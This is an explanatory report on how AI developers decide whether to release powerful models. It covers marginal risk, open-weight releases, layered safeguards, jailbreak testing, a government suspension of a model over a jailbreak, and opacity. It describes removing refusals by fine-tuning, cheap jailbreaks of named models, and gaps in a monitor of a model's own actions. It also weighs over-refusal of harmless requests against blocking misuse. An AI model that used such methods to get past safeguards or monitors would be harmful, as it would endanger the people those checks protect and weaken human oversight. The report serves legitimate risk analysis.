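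Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview's help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The median was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic's warning sign was a median of 2 for known weapons and a 4 from at least a third of the experts for new ones, so the model met only the first. Anthropic added classifiers to block help with known weapons, and concluded that the risk from new ones would remain low even with general release. It restricted the model for reasons other than biology.

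The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices cause harm. When evidence of such help has been uncertain, companies have mostly released models with safeguards rather than withholding them.

### The argument from marginal risk

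An uplift trial compares a model with the internet, but a release decision calls for a comparison with everything an attacker could already use, taking into account everything defenders already do. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what attackers could already cause despite those defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) put this idea at the centre of the debate about open weights, when Llama 2 was a leading open model.

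1. People already commit the harms in question without open models.
2. Society already has defences, and many of them work however the attacker prepared the attack. A spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
3. What counts against a release is the harm it adds to this existing level, after allowing for any new defences.
4. For most kinds of misuse, researchers had not properly measured that addition.
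5. So the evidence did not show that open models had made most kinds of misuse worse.

To support the fourth premise, the researchers checked whether seven earlier studies of misuse identified the threat, described the existing risk and defences, gave evidence of added risk, considered how easily defenders could adapt, and stated their assumptions. Six of the seven were incomplete. In a summary published by Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, they called one study from MIT a cautionary tale because it did not compare an open model with web search or closed models.

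Marginal risk assessments don't always support open release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image generators to depict a particular person, run them on a laptop and evade any safeguards. Such images had already harmed people.

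The third premise is the strongest. If a model gives attackers nothing they didn't have before, withholding it protects nobody. The fourth described research as of early 2024 and is now dated. The low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai was reporting that its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, just above Claude Fable 5's 83.8, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone who wants to rely on the 2024 assessment now would have to redo it first.

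A lack of evidence that a model adds much risk justifies releasing it only if the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put that burden on those who wanted to release it. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their framework cannot decide a release by itself, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What a restriction prevents

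Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at some serious harm and 2% succeed. A new model would raise the success rate to 3%, and a rival will publish an equally capable open model in six months. If the developer restricts its own model until then, it prevents

100 attempts × (0.03 − 0.02) × 0.5 years = 0.5 extra successes.

The importance of half a success depends on what a success means. Restricting the model is hardly worth the trouble if a success is a stolen credit card, but almost any delay would be worth it if a success is an epidemic. How the increase is described also matters. A rise in the success rate from 2% to 3% sounds alarming as an increase of half and trivial as an increase of one percentage point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths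 from sharks.

The calculation assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model also leads more people to try, and attempts rise from 100 to 150 a year, successes rise from 2 to 4.5 a year, and six months of restriction prevents 1.25. The calculation also leaves out what defenders do with the time. If they use the six months to cut the success rate with such models from 3% to 2.5%, and would not have done so otherwise, they prevent another 0.5 successes in every later year, at 100 attempts a year. Over a few years, this prevents more successes than the delay itself.

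The inputs are hard to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, from historical rates, incident reports and expert review, and then adding the model's effect. Even a careful trial leaves a wide range of possible effects. If the interval from Hong and colleagues applied here, the success rate with the model would lie between about 1.5% and 5.2%. The restriction could then prevent up to 1.6 successes, or it could prevent none and withhold a model that slightly hindered attackers.

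### Small additions and a rising baseline

The result in this example depends heavily on the rival's release in six months. Without it, the restriction would prevent one extra success every year for as long as it lasted. But the rival may be making the same calculation about the first developer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

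The forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes marginal-risk arguments with the analogy of a badly run laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, in a field where other laboratories do similar work. A reply to the post imagines three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If these are risks of causing some disaster, the chance that at least one developer causes it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, compared with 96% for two developers. Each of the three can therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk of 99.2%.

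Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time, and each new release raises that rate by a tenth of its previous value. No single release adds as much as half a percentage point, but after ten releases the rate is 5.2%. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that developers could unknowingly release an unacceptably dangerous technology this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a slippery slope.

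*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit references to competitors in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

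Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make this judgement reliably. It would have to measure a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, and companies already struggle to measure their own. Some risks, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users even if a model with equally weak safeguards already exists. Attackers can also combine two models to do things that neither model could do alone. One careless release could lead many companies to relax their safeguards at once. The researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

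A fixed baseline solves part of the problem. Measured against the original 2%, the tenth release in the example shows a rise of 3.2 percentage points, which is hard to overlook. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world before modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers often don't make clear which comparison they are making.

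However, a fixed baseline doesn't show whether one company's restriction would help. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another may achieve very little, however far total risk has risen. Developers therefore need both comparisons, and the objection about small additions only rules out using marginal risk as the sole test. The recent baseline shows what a particular restriction would prevent, and the fixed one shows whether total risk has grown so much that developers or governments need to act together.

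A fixed baseline also needs a limit on total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries compare the risk that remains after precautions with criteria they set in advance. AI companies have mostly not said how much total risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they define tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify, and all of them scored below 25%.

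### Why open weights need a stricter test

Suppose the developer in the example of 100 attempts a year was wrong, and its model really raises the success rate to 6%. If it hosts the model and cuts off access after noticing the mistake a month later, the model will have led to about a third of an extra success on average. If it has published the weights, there will be two extra successes by the time the rival's model arrives, and more afterwards. It may also never learn of its mistake, because it cannot see what people do with their copies. The same error does at least six times as much harm when the weights are published, so a developer should want better evidence before publishing them.

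Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people undid a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Users can weaken it by accident too, when they train a model further on ordinary data. A criminal doesn't need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else.

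Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability can be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous in an open-weight one. They want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, not how the model behaves at release. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the more durable protections, because attackers find it much harder to recover knowledge that a model never learned. But an attacker can still give the model the missing information or let it search the web.

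The largest open models are expensive to run, however, so Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3, far beyond an ordinary laptop. Open weights also let defenders run a model on their own computers and let researchers examine it without a company's permission. These benefits may justify some added risk, but the developer first has to measure that risk with the safeguards removed.

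### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the model as an attacker might. Other developers had mainly reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little when an attacker can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which assumed a technically expert group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

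OpenAI first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. It then trained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and, separately, at hacking. It compared the resulting models with three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3.

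The extra training helped gpt-oss considerably in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point. The training made little difference in hacking. Like o3, gpt-oss failed every exercise in a simulated network unless it had hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was below it too.

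OpenAI's second comparison was with other open models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected the release to add only slightly to the biological capability that was freely available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

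OpenAI avoided the worst of the baseline problem by asking both questions. The baseline set by other open models keeps rising, but the High threshold is fixed because it measures help to novices against the tools of 2021. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss harder than the other open models, which it did not put through the same hostile training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the better error to make before an irreversible release.

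The study may, however, understate the risk. Its training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and a determined attacker might build better tools around the model. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in the original training data, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without this step.

The margin below the threshold was smaller than the verdict might suggest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that on one test of practical biological knowledge, the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any one release being a big step, and expected that even small open models might reach those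 levels if progress continued.

### How open-weight developers decide now

A year later, Z.ai faced a similar decision about a more dangerous model. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, up from its predecessor's 24.4. Z.ai let vetted security partners try the model first and published the weights on 28 August, after missing its original date. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

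This was a very short staged release. In the example above, two weeks of restriction would prevent about 0.04 extra successes, so the delay was useful mainly for whatever testing and repairs it allowed. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai also launched a service that scans software for flaws, which could help defenders for much longer than two weeks.

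Z.ai announced three protections: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. The first two work only while Z.ai or another careful company hosts the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which attackers know how to remove. Comparing the model's scores with those of closed models therefore understates the risk that the release added. Fable 5, a closed model, may be about as good at finding flaws, but its users can't remove its classifiers.

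In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts possible open releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, where the model crosses a line such as giving a dangerous level of help with biological weapons, the developer should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's own model, GLM-5.3, as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, so Z.ai is partly judging its own decision.

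The framework also bases the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, this baseline rises, and an open model with the same dangerous ability moves into the lighter category without becoming any safer. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with fixed red lines and regular reviews of the accumulated risk. They also argue for moving a threshold when society has become more able to withstand the harm, which is a better reason than progress in closed models. For example, a given hacking ability is less dangerous when software is better patched.

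Chinese developers may soon lose the freedom to publish their models' weights. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI tools for hacking, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*. The controls would restrict the discovery of software flaws and require companies to register certain exports in advance. A developer can register a sale to a foreign customer, but it can't list everyone who receives weights that anyone can download and pass on.

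## When safeguards are strong enough for general release

A company that hosts its own model can keep safeguards running around it, which it can't do once the weights are public. Most release policies therefore let a company release a model with a dangerous capability if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The evaluation group METR compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they require new protections when a model reaches certain capability thresholds.

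### What "enough" means

OpenAI released Astra because it believed the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its Safety Advisory Group and leaders made the decision after an internal report on the safeguards, and the public version of that report leaves out details that could help attackers. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic judged that it had those safeguards when it launched Fable 5 in June. Neither company defines "sufficiently" or "reliably" with a number.

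A company could in principle calculate how strong its safeguards need to be. In the earlier example, criminals make 100 attempts a year and a new model would add one success. If safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, the model adds 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. That would be acceptable for stolen credit cards but perhaps not for epidemics. A company can only call its safeguards strong enough after it has said how much risk it accepts, and most companies haven't said.

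Anthropic thinks nobody can prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Outsiders can test whether this aim is met by measuring what a jailbreak costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. A $300 cost would deter almost nobody planning a serious attack. Cost is probably a better measure than the share of requests a model refuses, because attackers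 can keep trying, but it doesn't show how much harm they can do once they get through.

### The layers of protection

Astra and Fable 5 both rely on several safeguards at once, which engineers call defence in depth. Suppose someone asks Astra to write an attack on a company's server. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse, partly by exposing it to jailbreaks. If the model doesn't refuse, classifiers check the conversation in two stages. Fast classifiers flag anything related to biological, chemical or hacking risks, then a slower model examines the answer and blocks it if the risk is high. Some of the fast classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and can pause an answer that seems about to turn harmful.

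OpenAI may limit the account of a stranger who keeps asking. It can make Astra refuse most requests that could serve either attack or defence, withdraw access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, or ban the account. A business that serves many people through Astra can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the rest.

Companies also monitor use after the fact, because an attacker can split a job into innocent-looking steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for such patterns. This causes problems for customers with strict privacy rules. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft removed the model from its internal Copilot menu because the 30-day retention conflicted with its own policy of retaining nothing.

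The last layer is rapid response, in which staff investigate newly discovered jailbreaks and repair the safeguards. OpenAI runs such a programme around the clock.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model's trained refusals miss 8.5% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both miss 0.085 × 0.05, or about 0.4%. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusals, the combined system still misses 5%, the same as the classifier alone. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

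The discussion so far covers only danger that comes from a user. Astra could also do damage on its own initiative, so OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause its work. Because the monitor runs alongside the model, harm can happen before it intervenes. It also doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and on some requests through another it can raise an alert but not pause the work.

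### How OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals, 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The test used a fixed set of prompts that attacking AI models had written to get past GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. In one of the biology sets, Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. These results suggest that Astra resists most of the tricks that worked on older models, but Sol's score is a poor guide to how it treats ordinary requests. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

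The 91.5% figure measures only Astra's own refusals. OpenAI switched off the classifiers and other production safeguards for the test, so a real attacker should find it harder to get a harmful answer than the remaining 8.5% suggests. But the test used fixed prompts, and a real attacker can try something else after a refusal. The figure also doesn't show how dangerous the unrefused answers were, or how often Astra refuses honest people.

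OpenAI ran other tests to fill some of these gaps. In one, attackers adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. OpenAI also tested the model together with its safeguards. When it retried known cyber jailbreaks, none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known browser flaws. But a search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

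Four private companies also attacked the safeguards, with more information than an ordinary user gets about which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a technique to unlock behaviour that OpenAI meant to block while leaving the model able to do the task. These criteria are reasonable, since some jailbreaks make a model too confused to be useful, but the result does not rule out that some attacks got past the safeguards without meeting them.

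Together, these tests are good evidence that Astra is much harder to misuse than Sol. They are weaker evidence that it is safe enough for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI has not said what rate or severity of failure would have stopped the release.

Later outside tests at least make it possible to compare companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons a 1.4% chance of breaking the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt, and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

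### The cost of false positives

Stronger safeguards usually block more harmless requests too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

A classifier with a small error rate can wrongly flag many legitimate users because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 500,000 legitimate ones.

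| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest sessions | 499,995 | 9,499,905 | 9,999,900 |

The service stops about 500,000 honest sessions to catch 95 malicious ones, and 5 malicious sessions still get through. Only about one flagged session in 5,260 is malicious, so banning everyone the classifier flags would be unreasonable.

Whether the classifier is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrongful stop wastes $1 worth of a user's time, users lose about $5,300 worth of time for each malicious session caught. That is a small price if the session would have led to an attack on a hospital, but a high one if the attacker could have got the same answer from another model.

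A second check can reduce the number of honest sessions the service stops. Suppose a slower classifier clears 98% of the honest sessions that the first one flagged and still flags 95% of the malicious ones. The service now stops about 10,000 honest sessions and catches 90 malicious ones, while 10 get through. OpenAI's two-stage system uses the same approach.

The example also makes the classifier look more effective than it is, because an attacker it catches can try again, so account limits matter even when the classifier is good.

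Anthropic chose to accept many false positives with Fable 5. It sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that professionals also do (such as writing exploits), low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and harmless work such as debugging. It wants to block the first two groups, but a classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of the third group and some of the fourth. It calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin", and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who uses a jailbreak may then get help only with requests in the margin, and not with anything dangerous.

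The margin most affects people who defend computers, because their work most resembles an attack. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a small exploit to confirm a flaw, compared with 92% under the access given to defenders in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI warned before launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

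A model that refuses everything would score well on a test that counts only refused attacks. OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may have scored well on jailbreak tests partly because it tends to refuse legitimate requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures both how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and how well it answers harmless ones.

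### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers checked for dangerous topics and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users were told when this happened. This makes a false positive less frustrating than a refusal would, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Under 5% of sessions were flagged, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of those were legitimate.

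Anthropic had evidence that the safeguards were strong. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none. One testing partner made harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But these were single requests, which are easier to stop than a long conversation. The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. That result deserves more weight than the testing partner's, because a universal jailbreak is the kind of failure that matters most.

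At launch, Anthropic reported AISI's progress and warned that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks. It argued for release because any remaining ones would take so much work that Anthropic could find them in time.

### The suspension

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called US officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted the government that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

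The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, and by about 10 p.m. customers had lost access. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

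David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials did not see rival models as the same kind of threat because, in their view, none exceeded Mythos's level of ability.

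Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that such a finding did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules.

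### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak had unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the jailbreak opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration that Amazon had obtained. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

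Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security start-up, organised an open letter against the order. The signatories, who included security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that losing the model hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

Stamos also objected that Anthropic had no written standard to meet, as he told Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, by contrast, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do before the aircraft can fly again. Stamos pointed out that the jailbreak had defeated a protection that some rival models didn't have, so the government was punishing the company with the stricter safeguard. But he thought Anthropic had invited the reaction by playing up how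 far Mythos was ahead of other models.

The government's best argument is that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous than its rivals' models, and on 12 June officials could not be sure how far the jailbreak reached. A harmless failure might have been the first sign of a serious one. That uncertainty would justify a short pause while experts checked, and if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic would have been wise to offer one. It is a much weaker justification for an order that did not state what test would end it.

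On the evidence now public, Anthropic was right that this jailbreak added very little to what attackers could already do. The way the government reached its decision also inspires little confidence. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes legal doubts about using export law to control who may use a model, rather than who may receive the technology.

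### The return on 1 July

The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reported that government researchers had tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government issued the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

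The repair probably did more to settle the dispute than to prevent attacks. It blocked something that people could still do with other models, and it caused false positives for honest programmers. There is still a case for it, because attackers who find one gap in a safeguard may use it to find a larger one.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter, reserved the government's right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The June executive order had set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access, so developers still had no written rule on how bad a jailbreak had to be before they lost the right to sell a model.

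### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began work on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft that Anthropic published in July has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add up the scores:

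- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The total sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

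Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this rule, Amazon's finding would rate at or near the bottom of the scale if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's position in the June argument, that a jailbreak matters for what it adds to what other models can already do. That seems right for deciding how urgently to fix a single jailbreak. But as with other judgements of marginal risk, the baseline moves, so a jailbreak's severity rating can fall merely because rival models have become more dangerous.

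The scale alone would not have ended the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain. With it, they would at least have known which question to test first. An agreed scale would also need an agreed response to each level. Anthropic has promised to start work on protections immediately for the most severe class, but it hasn't named a level at which it would withdraw a model.

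In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own industry rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. But developers can only rate the jailbreaks they hear about. Anthropic opened a reporting channel for Fable 5 that lets researchers publish their findings after agreeing on the timing, but it doesn't pay them and accepts only cyber jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the channel unusually transparent and says most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

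## Opacity as a reason to restrict a system

A system can do well on its tests and still be too risky to use because nobody can tell how it reaches its answers. Medical researchers faced this problem in the mid-1990s with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die.

### The pneumonia model

The predictions were supposed to help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project compared several methods. Neural networks, which make predictions using many learned numbers that mean little to a human reader, were the most accurate.

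The comparison used AUC, the probability that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about the patient a single weight, scored 0.77. On another dataset, the network was ahead by only about 0.02.

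The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression. They were worried because another method, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

A doctor who relied on this rule might send asthmatic patients home, although they are in much greater danger without treatment. The rule described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. But the doctors needed to know how these patients would fare without intensive care, which the records didn't show.

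The networks had learned from the same data, so the researchers assumed they had picked up the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew how to remove it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they were more concerned about patterns they had not found. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

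An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the error, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care. Asthmatic patients in those records died less often, so a model that correctly treated asthma as a danger might have scored slightly worse than the dangerous model.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of readable model. It calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

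risk score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*(age and cancer together) + …

Each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at and, if necessary, redraw. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines so many decision trees that people can't follow the result. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the model was as accurate on this data as the best of the old neural networks.

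The new model confirmed the 1990s researchers' suspicion that there were other bad patterns. In its graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care.

### Three kinds of opacity

People call a system opaque for three different reasons, and each has its own remedy.

| What people can't tell | Example | What would help |
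|---|---|---|
| How the system's computations produce its output | The pneumonia networks | A readable model, or interpretability tests |
| What the system is doing, judging by the reasoning it writes | GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's | Measuring monitorability and protecting it during training |
| What the developer knows but has not published | COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending | Disclosure |

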